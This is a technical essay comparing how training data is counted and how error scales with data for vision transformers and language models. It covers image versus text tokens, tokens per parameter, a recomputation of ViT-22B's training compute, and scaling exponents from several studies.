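| Unit | ViT-22B | GPT-3 | ViT-22B ÷ GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items (images or words) | 11.6 billion | 225 billion | 0.05 |
| Tokens | 3.0 trillion | 300 billion | 10 |
| Compressed bytes | about 175 trillion | about 0.4 trillion | about 440 |
| Raw bytes | 1,750 trillion | 1.2 trillion | about 1,450 |

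The byte counts assume one byte per colour value and four bytes per text token. The compressed figures also assume that compression shrinks images tenfold and text threefold, which is typical of common formats. The answer changes by a factor of about 28,000 between the top and bottom rows.

When datasets are measured in items, a thumbnail of 16 by 16 pixels and a detailed photograph each count as one image. An image with several captions can also count as several examples. MSCOCO, a captioning dataset, has 82,783 training photographs with five captions each, so *Measuring dataset size in Machine Learning* records 413,915 examples.

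The same number of images can also be more useful from one dataset than from another. Zhai and colleagues found that models trained on JFT-3B outperformed those trained on JFT-300M even before training had covered as many images as JFT-300M contains. Neither set of models had needed to repeat images by then, so the JFT-3B images must have been more useful for some reason other than avoiding repetition. Switching to JFT-3B raised ImageNet accuracy by about one percentage point for small and large models alike.

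Chinese and Japanese do not put spaces between words, so a word count in either language depends on how a dictionary or program divides the text.

Bytes are the most obvious common unit, because computers store both images and text as bytes. But neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so a 4K photograph, with four times as many pixels as a full-HD one, doesn't give a classifier four times as much information about what it shows. Text is less redundant, though its byte count varies with the writing system. Epoch AI roughly estimates that a gigabyte holds about 200 million words of English but 111 million of Japanese.

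**Compressed bytes.** Compression removes some of this redundancy, but the resulting size depends on the method. JPEG discards detail that people rarely notice, and a higher compression setting produces a smaller file from the same photograph. Camera noise compresses badly, so a grainy picture can count as more data than a clean one.

The number of tokens per image depends on the patch size and resolution chosen for the model, not on the dataset. With 14-pixel patches at a resolution of 224 pixels, ViT-22B's 11.6 billion images come to 3.0 trillion tokens. Using 32-pixel patches would reduce the total to 0.6 trillion, while keeping 14-pixel patches and raising the resolution to 518 pixels would increase it to about 16 trillion.

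A patch also contains far more raw data than a text token. A text token is one entry from a vocabulary of about 50,000, which takes at most 15.6 bits to specify. A 14-by-14-pixel patch has 588 colour values, or 4,704 bits before compression.

**Information.** The ideal unit would measure how much a model can learn from a dataset. Information theory offers precise definitions of information, but one of them, the length of the shortest possible description of a dataset, cannot be computed in general, and others are hard to estimate. Even an exact figure would include details such as the pattern of leaves in a picture of a tree, which may not matter for recognizing the tree.

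The information in what each model had to predict can be roughly bounded. Choosing one of JFT's 30,000 labels takes at most 14.9 bits, about the same as choosing a text token. If every image had one label, the 11.6 billion images ViT-22B saw would provide at most 4 percent as many bits of targets as GPT-3's 300 billion tokens. JFT images can have several labels, which would raise this figure, but repeated passes over the images provide no new labels, which would lower it. By this measure, ViT-22B had far less to learn from than GPT-3 despite processing ten times as many tokens, though the measure ignores whatever ViT-22B learned from the structure of the images themselves.

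### Tokens per parameter

Researchers often divide a language model's training tokens by its parameters to judge whether it had enough data for its size. The same arithmetic works for vision transformers:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens seen | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1.7 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 16 trillion | 40 |
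| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion active | 33 trillion | 670 |
| ViT-22B | 21.7 billion | 3.0 trillion | 137 |
| ViT-g | 1.0 billion | 4.1 trillion | 4,050 |
| SoViT-400m | 0.43 billion | 10.2 trillion | 24,000 |

The vision transformers have high ratios of tokens to parameters mainly because they are small. SoViT-400m processed fewer tokens than Llama 3.1 405B but has about a thousandth as many parameters. Small language models can have high ratios too. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 1,900 per parameter.

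Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a well-known rule of thumb for dense language models. DeepMind derived the rule from text, so ViT-22B's ratio of 137 does not show that it had about seven times as much data as it needed. ViT-22B's ratio also depends on patch size and image resolution. The same photographs would give a ratio of 26 with 32-pixel patches, or about 730 at a resolution of 518 pixels. Counted in images, ViT-22B saw roughly one for every two parameters.

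For mixture-of-experts models, the ratio also depends on whether one counts active or total parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on 670 tokens per active parameter but only 21 per total parameter, so it can look either heavily trained for its size or almost exactly in line with Chinchilla.

### Did ViT-22B use 1.9 or 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP?

Tokens are the right unit for estimating training compute with the 6ND rule, despite their faults as a measure of data, because a transformer does nearly the same arithmetic for an image patch as for a piece of a word. For ViT-22B, the rule gives 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP, about twice the 1.9 × 10²³ that Epoch AI lists. ViT-22B used about 1.2 times as much compute as GPT-3 by the first estimate and about 0.6 times as much by the second.

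The discrepancy could come from the word "core". Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues report a speed of 1,150 tokens per second "per core" for ViT-22B, and Padlewski (2023) gives the same figure in *ViT-22B*, a set of conference slides about the model. Dehghani's team trained the model on Google's TPU v4 chips, each of which contains two cores. The chip's peak speed is 2.75 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so each core can reach at most 1.375 × 10¹⁴.

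That speed is about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. To reach it, half a chip would have to run at 109 percent of its peak, which is impossible. A whole chip would run at 54.5 percent of its peak, or at the reported 54.9 percent once the operations for comparing queries with keys are included. Dehghani and colleagues must therefore have used "core" to mean a whole chip.

The two readings of "core" give different estimates of total compute. At 1,150 tokens per second per core, 3.0 trillion tokens take 2.58 billion core-seconds. If a core is a whole chip running at 54.9 percent of its peak, the total is 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP. If it is half a chip, the total is 1.95 × 10²³ FLOP, which is very close to Epoch AI's figure. The whole-chip reading is correct, and it implies that the 1,024 chips needed about 29 days rather than about 15.

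This is a plausible explanation of Epoch AI's number, but another mistake would give the same result. Some software counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, which would also halve the total, to 1.94 × 10²³. Epoch AI's *Estimation* says that its database counts them as two, and that it prefers counting operations to estimating from hardware when a developer has published enough detail. Following both rules gives 3.9 × 10²³. The higher figure is therefore right, but we can't tell from the arithmetic which mistake, if either, led to the lower one.

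An error of this size does not change ViT-22B's position among large models. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) counted 81 models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, a threshold that ViT-22B passes on either estimate. It found no other vision model near the frontier of compute, except generative ones.

The published pretraining compute for SoViT-400m is similarly easy to misread, because it covers only the forward pass. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues report 9 trillion GFLOPs, or 9 × 10²¹ FLOP, which roughly matches their 221 billion operations per image multiplied by 40 billion images (8.8 × 10²¹). The forward pass alone accounts for those 221 billion operations, since 2 operations per parameter per token, with 428 million parameters and 256 tokens, come to 219 billion. Training also needs the backward pass, which triples the total to about 2.6 × 10²². On this basis,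 ViT-22B used about 15 times as much training compute as SoViT-400m. Comparing ViT-22B's full training compute with only the forward passes of SoViT-400m would give a ratio of 44.

### Which comparisons of data size are meaningful?

The amount of training data can be compared directly between two vision transformers or between two language models, as long as both figures count the same thing. For example, the extended JFT has about 13 times as many images as JFT-300M, and Qwen3 was trained on about 26 times as many tokens as Chinchilla. But a claim that ViT-22B had "more data" than GPT-3 has no definite meaning unless it specifies a unit, because ViT-22B was trained on images and GPT-3 on text.

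The number of passes through the training data can be compared between vision and language models because it doesn't depend on the unit. Google trained ViT-22B on about three passes through its images and SoViT-400m on about thirteen, while OpenAI still had unused text when it finished training GPT-3. These counts don't show whether repetition did any harm, which depends on the model and the training method.

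Growth rates and scaling exponents do not depend on the unit used to count data. Suppose the reducible loss of a vision transformer follows a·D^(−b), where D is the number of images. If each image is split into 256 patches, the number of patches is D′ = 256D, and the same curve becomes a·256^b·D′^(−b). The coefficient changes, but the exponent b stays the same. We can therefore compare the fraction by which ten times as many images reduce a vision transformer's reducible loss with the fraction by which ten times as much text reduces a language model's, without deciding how many words equal one image.

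Counting images in tokens works only if the number of patches per image stays fixed. Raising the resolution from 224 to 518 pixels multiplies the tokens by more than five without adding any images, and there is no reason to expect this to help as much as five times as many images would.

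## Does labelled image data scale like unlabelled text?

For both labelled images and unlabelled text, error falls roughly as a power of the amount of data, until model size or task difficulty prevents further improvement. Whether error falls equally fast for both is much less clear. In an early side-by-side comparison, image classifiers had exponents about five times as large as those of language models, but a study two years later used a different formula and found almost equal ones. Much of the apparent difference comes from the choice of formula and how researchers measure error. A clearer difference is that a label gives a model far less to predict than a passage of text does.

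Some researchers write exponents with a minus sign, so −0.3 and 0.3 can describe the same curve. Ignoring the sign, a larger exponent means faster improvement.

### Comparisons from before the vision transformer

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) used one method to fit curves for several fields, which took about 50 years of processor time. They cut each training set into subsets of very different sizes, trained networks of several sizes on each subset and kept the best result, so their curves show the lowest error that a well-chosen model reaches with a given amount of data.

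The language models were recurrent networks and the image classifiers were ResNets, so none of them were transformers. Recurrent networks are an older design that reads a text one word or character at a time, and these learned from up to 40 percent of a billion-word corpus. ResNets slide small filters across a picture, and these learned from between 1 and 800 photographs per ImageNet category.

| Task | Measure | Exponent | Error remaining after a tenfold increase in data |
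|---|---|---|---|
| Next word | loss | 0.066 | 86% |
| Next character | loss | 0.094 | 81% |
| ImageNet | loss | 0.350 | 45% |
| ImageNet | top-1 error | 0.309 | 49% |
| ImageNet | top-5 error | 0.488 | 33% |

Top-1 error is the share of photographs for which the model's first guess is wrong, and top-5 error is the share for which its five best guesses are all wrong. If the exponents are taken at face value, halving the loss requires about 7 times as much data for images and about 36,000 times as much for words.

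The exponents hardly depended on the network's design. Two quite different recurrent designs had nearly the same exponent for predicting words, and adding layers changed the loss but not how fast it fell with more data. Hestness and colleagues concluded that a better design shifts the curve down without making it steeper. If so, their exponents might carry over to transformers, though they did not test that.

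They also measured how fast the size of the best model grew with the amount of data. With ten times as many ImageNet photographs, the best ResNet had about 3.7 times as many parameters. With ten times as much text, the best word-level language model was 4.9 to 6 times as large, depending on the design. The best model size therefore grew more slowly with labelled images than with text, at least up to the 800,000 or so photographs they used.

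In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (2017), Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues trained a 101-layer ResNet on 10, 30, 100 and 300 million images from JFT-300M, Google's weakly labelled collection. They then tested how much its features helped with other tasks, such as finding the objects in a photograph. The scores rose by a roughly constant amount each time the data grew tenfold, so they described the relationship as logarithmic. According to *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021), Mahajan and colleagues found the same pattern in 2018 with Instagram images, using hashtags as labels.

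Over this range, a logarithm is almost impossible to tell apart from the kind of power law that Hestness and colleagues found. The object-detection score was 31.9 out of 100 with 30 million images and 36.8 with 300 million. Extending the logarithm to 3 billion images would give a score of 41.7. A power law for the shortfall from 100, drawn through the same two points, would give 41.3.

Replacing ImageNet with JFT-300M also helped the larger network more, raising the detection score by 3 points for a 152-layer ResNet and by 1.87 points for a 50-layer one. Each network made four passes over its subset, so networks given larger subsets also trained for longer, and some of the improvement could have come from the extra compute. However, Sun and colleagues had chosen their training settings from experience with a million images, and they thought better settings would have shown larger gains.

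### One formula for images and text

Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, fitted a single formula to six image datasets and three text datasets. Its core is

error = a·n^(−α) + b·m^(−β) + c

where n is the number of training examples, m the number of parameters and c a floor. The first term shrinks as the data grow and the second as the model grows. If the model is small, the second term stays large and more data barely help. A further function around this core stops the predicted error from rising above the level of random guessing when n or m is tiny.

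They trained 42 to 49 combinations of model and data size for each dataset. The data exponent α was 0.75 for ImageNet and 0.74 for WikiText-103, a set of about 100 million words from Wikipedia.

Rosenfeld and colleagues also tested how well the formula predicted the errors of larger models trained on more data. They fitted it only to models with at most a sixteenth of the full parameter count, trained on at most an eighth of the data. Its predictions for the larger models were off by an average of 4.5 percent for ImageNet and 0.5 percent for WikiText-103.

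The match between ImageNet's exponent (0.75) and WikiText-103's (0.74) is partly luck, because the image datasets differed from each other by much more than that. The exponents for the other image datasets ranged from 0.40 for photographs of textures to 1.10 for photographs of aircraft, and those for text ranged from 0.74 to 1.01.

ImageNet's exponent is 0.31 in one study and 0.75 in the other, mainly because only one study's formula includes a floor. A curve that levels off towards a floor becomes flatter as the data grow, and a formula without a floor can only represent this with a smaller exponent. Rosenfeld and colleagues also gave model size its own term, so a small model does not make the data look less useful in their fit.

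The fitted error floor applies only to ResNets trained on ImageNet alone. The formula puts it at just under 20 percent, however large the ResNet and however many photographs of the same kind it is trained on. ViT-G later got below 10 percent error after training on 3 billion other images. The exponent fitted with the floor may be just as specific to that setup.

### Kaplan's data curve for text

For transformers trained on text, Kaplan and colleagues measured the effect of data separately. They trained a model with 36 layers and a width of 1,280, or about 700 million parameters, on subsets of a web corpus of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They stopped each run when the loss on unseen text no longer fell. The exponent relating loss to dataset size was 0.095, close to the 0.094 that Hestness and colleagues had found for characters with a recurrent network. When Kaplan and colleagues varied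 model size and data together, they got 0.103.

Like Hestness and colleagues, they fitted the curve without a floor for irreducible loss. Adding one would raise the exponent. Their formula gives a loss of about 4.05 at the small end of the range and 2.09 at the large end. With a floor of 1.0, the reducible loss would fall from 3.05 to 1.09, and the exponent would be about 0.15. With a floor of 1.5, the exponent would be about 0.21.

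The data limit how high the floor could be. With a floor of 1.0, the loss in the middle of the range would be about 0.09 lower than on a curve with no floor. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that repeating a run with a different random start changes the loss by about 0.02, so they could probably have seen a bend of 0.09. A modest floor is compatible with their results but would not raise the exponent to anywhere near 0.75.

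### Vision transformers from 5 million to 2 billion parameters

In *Revisiting the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, a post on Google Research's blog, Sun and colleagues had called for tests with more than a billion images. Zhai and colleagues ran such tests in 2021, using vision transformers with between 5 million and 2 billion parameters. They trained the models on 1 to 13 million images from the public ImageNet-21k dataset and on 30 million to 3 billion images from Google's JFT data. The smallest runs took less than a day on one processor core, and the largest took more than 10,000 core-days.

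They judged the models mainly by their 10-shot error on ImageNet, rather than by how well the models predicted JFT labels. To measure this error, they froze each model, gave a simple classifier ten labelled photographs from each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, and counted how many new photographs the classifier got wrong. They also tested the models after further training on all of ImageNet.

The best results at each level of compute followed the formula

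E = a(C + d)^(−b) + c

Here E is the error rate and C is the training compute. It is not the number of images, so b can't be compared directly with any of the data exponents above. The other terms are constants:

- a sets the overall level of the curve.
- b is the exponent, which determines how fast the error falls.
- c is the floor, the error that would remain with unlimited compute.
- d keeps the error finite when there is almost no compute. Even a model that always names the most common category is sometimes right.

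A worked example shows what c and d do. Suppose a is 0.6, b is 0.3, c is 0.1 and d is 0.5. These values are invented, but they give a realistic-looking curve:

| Compute C | Power law alone, aC^(−b) | Full formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 239% | 83% |
| 1 | 60% | 63% |
| 10 | 30% | 40% |
| 100 | 15% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 8% | 18% |
| 10,000 | 4% | 14% |

With very little compute, the power law alone gives an impossible error rate of 239 percent, which the d term in the full formula prevents. With a lot of compute, the power law's error rate approaches zero, whereas the full formula's levels off at 10 percent. Zhai and colleagues call the full formula a double-saturating power law because it flattens at both ends. In their results, the straight middle part covered a little more than two orders of magnitude of compute. The same form also described the runs on ImageNet-21k.

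### Which models gain from more images?

The formula combines the effects of model size, data and training time. Zhai and colleagues also published the results of individual runs, which show the effect of the data for one model at a time. The table gives the best 10-shot ImageNet accuracy that each model reached with each amount of JFT data:

| Model | Parameters | 30 million images | 300 million | 1 billion | 3 billion |
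|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ti/16 | 5.5 million | 51.6% | 51.9% | 52.2% | 52.1% |
| S/16 | 22 million | 66.5% | 67.5% | 67.4% | 67.6% |
| B/16 | 86 million | 71.4% | 76.3% | 76.7% | 76.8% |
| L/16 | 303 million | 72.2% | 79.5% | 81.0% | 81.5% |

The smallest model gained almost nothing from a hundred times as many images. B/16 gained nearly 5 points between 30 and 300 million images, but only half a point between 300 million and 3 billion. L/16 gained 7.3 points and then 1.5 over the same two increases, and was still improving between 1 and 3 billion. Sun and colleagues had already found with ResNets that the gain from more data depends on model size, and Rosenfeld and colleagues' formula predicts this when the model-size term dominates.

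More images helped L/16 mainly by reducing how often it saw each one. After 30,000 training steps, or about 120 million images seen, its accuracy was between 57 and 59 percent with every dataset. By then it had made only four passes through the smallest dataset, which had 30 million images. With that dataset, accuracy peaked after about 55 passes and then fell from 72.2 to 67.2 percent as training continued, a sign that the model was memorising its training images. With 1 or 3 billion images, accuracy was still improving when training ended, after about 16 billion images seen.

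Data and model size interact in a similar way in text. Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss stops improving if either the model or the dataset stays fixed while the other grows. Larger models also learn more from each example in both fields. Zhai and colleagues report that the smaller Ti/16 had to process nearly 100 times as many images as L/16 to reach the same 10-shot error, or about 20 times as many if the models got further training on ImageNet.

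The evidence for gains beyond a billion images is weaker than later summaries suggest. *Scaling Remote Sensing Foundation Models* (2025) cites Zhai and colleagues for the claim that data remain the limiting factor even with billions of images. But L/16, the largest model with published 10-shot results for more than one dataset size, gained only half a point when the data grew from 1 billion to 3 billion images. That gain could be partly noise, since some of the small models' results differ by as much as a point between datasets for no apparent reason. ViT-g and ViT-G, which should benefit most from additional images, were reported only with 3 billion. They scored 84.5 and 84.9 percent, so larger models do better with 3 billion images, but we can't tell how much worse they would have done with 1 billion.

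Scores on the test may also have been nearing their maximum. ViT-G scored more than 5 points higher than the earlier ViT-Huge on the 10-shot test. After further training on ImageNet, however, it scored 90.81 percent on a version of ImageNet with corrected labels, compared with 90.72 percent for ViT-Huge. Zhai and colleagues took this as a sign that ImageNet classification was close to saturation. A flat curve on such a test does not necessarily mean that the model has stopped learning.

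### Can the exponents be compared?

Researchers usually plot a language model's loss on the task it was trained for, but a vision transformer's error rate on a different task. Loss and error rate can behave differently even for one model. Suppose a classifier gives the correct category of an image a probability of 0.4 and every other category less. Its first choice is right, and its loss is 0.92. If the probability rises to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.11 but the error rate doesn't change.

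Hestness and colleagues found that the same ResNets had exponents of 0.31, 0.35 or 0.49 depending on whether they measured top-1 error, loss or top-5 error. They wrote that exponents for loss and classification error could not be compared directly. Their exponents for loss, 0.350 for images and 0.066 for words, are a fairer comparison, but both come from fits without a floor for irreducible loss. Text probably has the higher floor relative to its loss, since many sentences can continue in several reasonable ways while most ImageNet photographs have one correct category. Leaving out the floor would then lower the text exponent more than the image exponent.

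*Neural Scaling Laws for Deep Regression* (2025) reports that loss also follows a power law in the size of the labelled dataset when networks predict continuous quantities instead of categories. This was true for a vision transformer, a ResNet and a simple fully connected network, so the power law is not a side effect of counting misclassifications.

Another problem is that better performance on the training task does not always mean better performance on a different task. When Zhai and colleagues put a stronger penalty on large weights in the final layer, their models got worse at predicting JFT labels but better at the few-shot ImageNet test. For text, the two are much more closely linked. Kaplan and colleagues tested their language models on books and Wikipedia as well as on web pages like those in the training data, and the losses fell in parallel. Training loss is therefore a reasonable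 guide to how a language model does on other text.

Even with one model and one measure, the exponent is hard to estimate. In *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022) trained the vision transformer B/16 on JFT-300M and plotted its 10-shot ImageNet error against the number of images seen. They fitted power laws with an error floor to the results up to 500 million images, then checked the predictions against the results between 1 and 2 billion images. Exponents from 0.24 to 0.40 fitted the early results almost equally well. The best fit had an exponent of 0.24, but an exponent of 0.40 predicted the later results most accurately.

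A hundred times as many images leave 33 percent of the reducible error if the exponent is 0.24, but 16 percent if it is 0.40. To pass through the same points, however, the curve with the larger exponent has to level off at a higher error, so it predicts faster progress towards a worse final result.

The scaling exponent for L/16 depends on whether its error is assumed to have a floor. Its error was 27.8 percent with 30 million images, 20.5 with 300 million, 19.0 with 1 billion and 18.5 with 3 billion. Without a floor, the exponent shrinks from 0.13 to 0.06 to 0.02 over the three steps, as if additional data were rapidly losing their value. If L/16 can't get below 18 percent error, the exponents are 0.59, 0.76 and 0.63, which are fairly steady. We can't determine which description is right from four measurements with half a percentage point of noise.

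Alabdulmohsin and colleagues proposed a more flexible formula:

(ε − ε∞)/(ε₀ − ε)^α = βx^(−b)

Here ε is the error after x examples, ε∞ is the floor, ε₀ is the error from random guessing, and α and β are fitted constants. If α is zero, this is the ordinary power law with a floor. A larger α lets the curve start flat near the guessing level before it follows the power law. This version gave the best predictions in more than 70 percent of the 72 image-classification tests.

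They also applied their formulas to five language models with between 17 million and 1.1 billion parameters. This is the closest thing to a like-for-like comparison for transformers. The exponents were close to one third when the formula included a floor, well within the vision transformer's range of 0.24 to 0.40. Without the floor, the exponents were much smaller and the predictions were 9 to 25 times less accurate.

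| Study | Images | Text | Floor in the formula? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hestness and colleagues | 0.31 to 0.49 | 0.066 to 0.094 | no |
| Kaplan and colleagues | not tested | 0.095 to 0.103 | no |
| Rosenfeld and colleagues | 0.40 to 1.10 | 0.74 to 1.01 | yes |
| Alabdulmohsin and colleagues | 0.24 to 0.40 (one model) | about 0.33 | yes |

Each row uses its own models and measures, so only comparisons within a row mean much. The gap between images and text is large in the only row that has both and no floor, and it disappears in the rows with a floor. These results don't show that the true exponents are equal, because the last row compares 10-shot error with a rescaled text loss, and its floors are for models of fixed size, so they include error from the model being too small. But there is no good evidence here that labelled images improve a model at a fundamentally different rate from text.

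Even within the last row, vision and language models differ in how the exponent changes with model size. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues found that the larger of the two vision models in each family had the larger exponent, while among the language models the exponent seemed to fall slightly with size. This is weak evidence at most, because each vision family had only two sizes.

An exponent also only partly measures how well something scales when the formula has other terms. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) instead compares CLIP and MaMMUT, two designs trained on captioned images, by the slopes of their fitted curves at chosen amounts of compute. These slopes can be compared because both designs are evaluated on the same tests. Vision transformers and language models share no such test, so the slope of an ImageNet error curve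 can't be compared with the slope of a text loss curve.

### Why would exponents differ at all?

One theoretical reason for exponents to vary is that some data are more repetitive than others, and a new example adds less the more it resembles earlier ones. *Scaling Laws are Redundancy Laws* (2025) derives the formula α = 2s/(2s + ρ) for the exponent, where ρ measures the redundancy of the data as the model represents them and s describes the smoothness of the function the model has to learn. If s is 0.5, raising ρ from 1 to 4 lowers the exponent from 0.5 to 0.2.

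This fits the wide range of exponents that Rosenfeld and colleagues found among image datasets, and *Meta-Scaling Laws* (2026) cites similar work in which exponents vary predictably with the data's characteristics. But it doesn't settle the comparison with text, because we can't tell from the raw files whether photographs or sentences should have the larger exponent. Neighbouring pixels are highly redundant, but the formula concerns redundancy in the model's representation, where much of that repetition may already be gone.

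### How much can a model learn from one label?

Another rough way to compare labelled images with text is to count the bits the model has to predict. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. An image with one of JFT's roughly 30,000 labels gives the model at most 14.9 bits to predict, even though the image takes up 256 tokens.

A 256-token text gives a model 256 predictions, and the loss of a trained model provides an estimate of how much information is left to predict. Kaplan's formula gives a loss of about 2.09 nats per token for the full corpus, which equals 3.0 bits per token, or about 770 bits for the whole text. The maximum is 15.6 bits per token, or about 4,000 bits in total, but the estimate is much lower because most tokens are partly predictable from those before them. At 770 bits, the text has around 50 times as much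 left to predict as a 256-token image with one label.

By the same arithmetic, ImageNet's 1,000 roughly equal categories give 10 bits per photograph, so all 1.28 million labels would fit into 1.6 megabytes. JFT-300M has 375 million labels from 18,291 categories, which come to at most 0.7 gigabytes. The 23 billion tokens of Kaplan's corpus, at 3.0 bits each, come to 8.6 gigabytes. A text corpus that is small by current standards therefore contains at least 13 times as much information to predict as the labels of 300 million images.

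The estimate leaves out several things, some of which raise the figure for images and some of which lower it.

JFT-300M has an average of 1.26 labels per image, which raises the upper limit from about 14 to 18 bits per image. More thorough labelling would raise it much further. Sun and colleagues tested their models on 14,000 images with about 37 labels each, drawn from 6,000 categories. Choosing 37 categories out of 6,000 takes up to about 320 bits. The true figure is lower because labels overlap in meaning. For example, an image labelled "apple" must also count as "fruit". Even so, the comparison shows that the signal is small partly because of sparse labelling, and not only because of the nature of images.

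Sun and colleagues estimate that about 20 percent of the labels in JFT-300M are wrong, which reduces the information the labels carry about the true categories. If a wrong label were equally likely to be any other category, each label would carry at most 10.6 bits of that information instead of 14.2. But real mistakes follow patterns, such as confusing a tortoise with tortoise-shell glasses, and a model can learn those patterns as if they were correct labelling.

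Categories are also very unequal in size, which makes the average label easier to guess. JFT-300M has more than 2 million images of flowers but only 131 of train conductors, and over 3,000 of its categories have fewer than 100 images each. Redundancy lowers the total further, because the model can already predict the label of a second, near-identical photograph of the same flower.

Bits also differ in how useful they are. Many of the bits in a text concern details such as which name or synonym comes next, while a category label always describes what the picture shows. An experiment by Sun and colleagues suggests that the number of bits in a label matters less than one might expect. They trained one network on 30 million images using only the 941 JFT categories that match ImageNet's, and another on 30 million images using all 18,291. Using fewer categories lowers the maximum information per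 label from 14.2 to 9.9 bits, but the object-detection score fell only from 31.9 to 31.2. They concluded that the benefit of JFT came from more images rather than more categories.

The difference in bits can't explain a difference in exponents either, because an exponent stays the same whether one counts the data in images or in bits. The estimate does suggest that a label captures only a small part of what a model could learn from a photograph. Training on the images without labels gives the model many more targets per picture.

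## Do images scale like text when the class labels are removed?

Images scale like text when a transformer learns from both by predicting one token after another. The loss then falls along a power law towards a floor, regularly enough to forecast the loss of larger runs. The exponents differ from those for text, but they also differ between copies of the same photographs at different resolutions, so images have no single exponent.

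Most current image encoders learn instead by comparing several views of an image or by matching images with captions. Their training losses can't be compared with a text loss, so researchers judge them on other tasks, and whether they scale like text depends on the task. As encoders trained on images alone have grown, they have become clearly better at helping a language model answer questions about pictures, but only slightly better at classification. In long training runs, they have become worse at marking out the shapes of objects.

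### The same model on text, images and video

Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues made the most direct comparison in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020). They trained GPT-style transformers to predict the next token of images and videos, and compared the results with those for GPT-3 and other text models.

The images were about 100 million photographs from the web, shrunk to 8, 16 or 32 pixels a side. Each colour value was one token, so a 32-pixel image had 3,072 tokens (32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each). In a further test, a separate network compressed 64-pixel images into 256 or 1,024 codes, each used as one token. The video data was about 100 hours long, cut into clips of 16 compressed frames.

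For each kind of data, they fitted the loss of models of different sizes with the formula

L = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

where N is the number of parameters, α the exponent, L∞ the irreducible loss and N₀ a constant.

| Data | Tokens per item | Exponent for model size | Reducible loss left after a tenfold increase in parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | varies | 0.070 | 85% |
| Images, 8 pixels a side | 192 | 0.24 | 58% |
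| Images, 16 pixels | 768 | 0.22 | 60% |
| Images, 32 pixels | 3,072 | 0.13 | 74% |
| Images, 64 pixels, as 256 codes | 256 | 0.13 | 74% |
| Images, 64 pixels, as 1,024 codes | 1,024 | 0.14 | 72% |
| Video, 16 frames | 4,096 | 0.24 | 58% |

This is the strongest evidence that images scale like text, because the training objective and the measure are the same for both and the models are nearly the same. The image models had more layers relative to their width, which worked better for images. One formula fits every row, and the best model size for a given amount of compute grew as roughly the 0.7 power of compute in every domain.

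In the table, images appear to improve two to three times as fast as text, partly because of the formula used. Henighan and colleagues could fit a floor for images and video but not for text, because even the largest language models showed no clear sign of levelling off. As with the data curve of Kaplan and colleagues, adding a floor would raise the text exponent. With a floor of 1.0, it would be about 0.14 between 100 million and 100 billion parameters, almost the same as for 32-pixel images. Nobody knows the true floor for text, so we can't tell from this comparison whether images or text have the larger exponent.

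### Why does the exponent change with resolution?

The three sets of raw images in the table are the same photographs at different sizes. Going from 8 to 32 pixels a side nearly halves the exponent. Resolution changes what the model has to predict, since an 8-pixel thumbnail is mostly a few patches of colour, while a 32-pixel one has edges, textures and recognisable objects.

The fitted formulas imply that a billion-parameter model is close to perfect on the smallest images but far from it on the largest. Its reducible loss, which estimates how far its predictions are from the true distribution of images, is about 4 nats per image at 8 pixels, 28 at 16 pixels and 360 at 32 pixels. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.)

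An exponent therefore applies only to one kind of data at a given resolution and encoding. The values 0.24 and 0.13 describe the small images chosen for the experiment, not vision in general. A 224-by-224-pixel photograph, the usual input to a vision transformer, has 150,528 colour values. At one token per value, that is about 49 times as many tokens as the largest images in the experiment, so extending the trend that far would be a guess.

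Text doesn't have a single exponent either. Henighan and colleagues also trained models on 32-pixel images joined to their captions. The exponent was 0.037 to 0.039 for the caption tokens, little more than half the value for ordinary text, and 0.15 to 0.16 for the image tokens.

### Classification improved after the loss had flattened

Henighan and colleagues tested whether a flattening loss curve means that a model has little left to learn. They turned their 32-pixel image models into classifiers by replacing the last layer and training the whole network further on ImageNet photographs of the same size, this time with labels.

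Above about 10 million parameters, the models' loss in predicting pixels was already approaching its lower limit, but their classification error kept falling as a power law in model size. Pretraining on unlabelled images made little difference to the smallest models but greatly improved the larger ones. Models of the same sizes trained from scratch to classify images began to overfit.

A rough calculation suggests why the two curves can separate. The loss floor for a 32×32-pixel image is about 6,800 nats, nearly all of it from unpredictable detail. Identifying which of ImageNet's 1,000 categories an image belongs to takes at most 6.9 nats, about a thousandth as much. Even a large improvement in recognising objects could therefore barely change the total loss.

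Later work on predicting pixels has also found regular scaling. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining*, trained transformers on 32×32-pixel versions of the JFT-300M images without using the labels. From runs of up to 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, they predicted how well a model trained with five times as much compute would do on ImageNet. They expected a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's frozen features, to reach 46.39 percent accuracy, and it reached 46.41 percent.

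But a method can scale regularly and still be inefficient. Yan and colleagues estimate that predicting pixels would need about 10²⁴ FLOP to reach 80 percent on ImageNet. They estimate that DINO, which compares views of an image, needs 2.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP for comparable performance, almost 5,000 times less. Pixel prediction is the visual method most like language modelling, but the extra compute it needs is a good reason why developers of image encoders mostly use other methods.

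### Learning from images alone at larger scale

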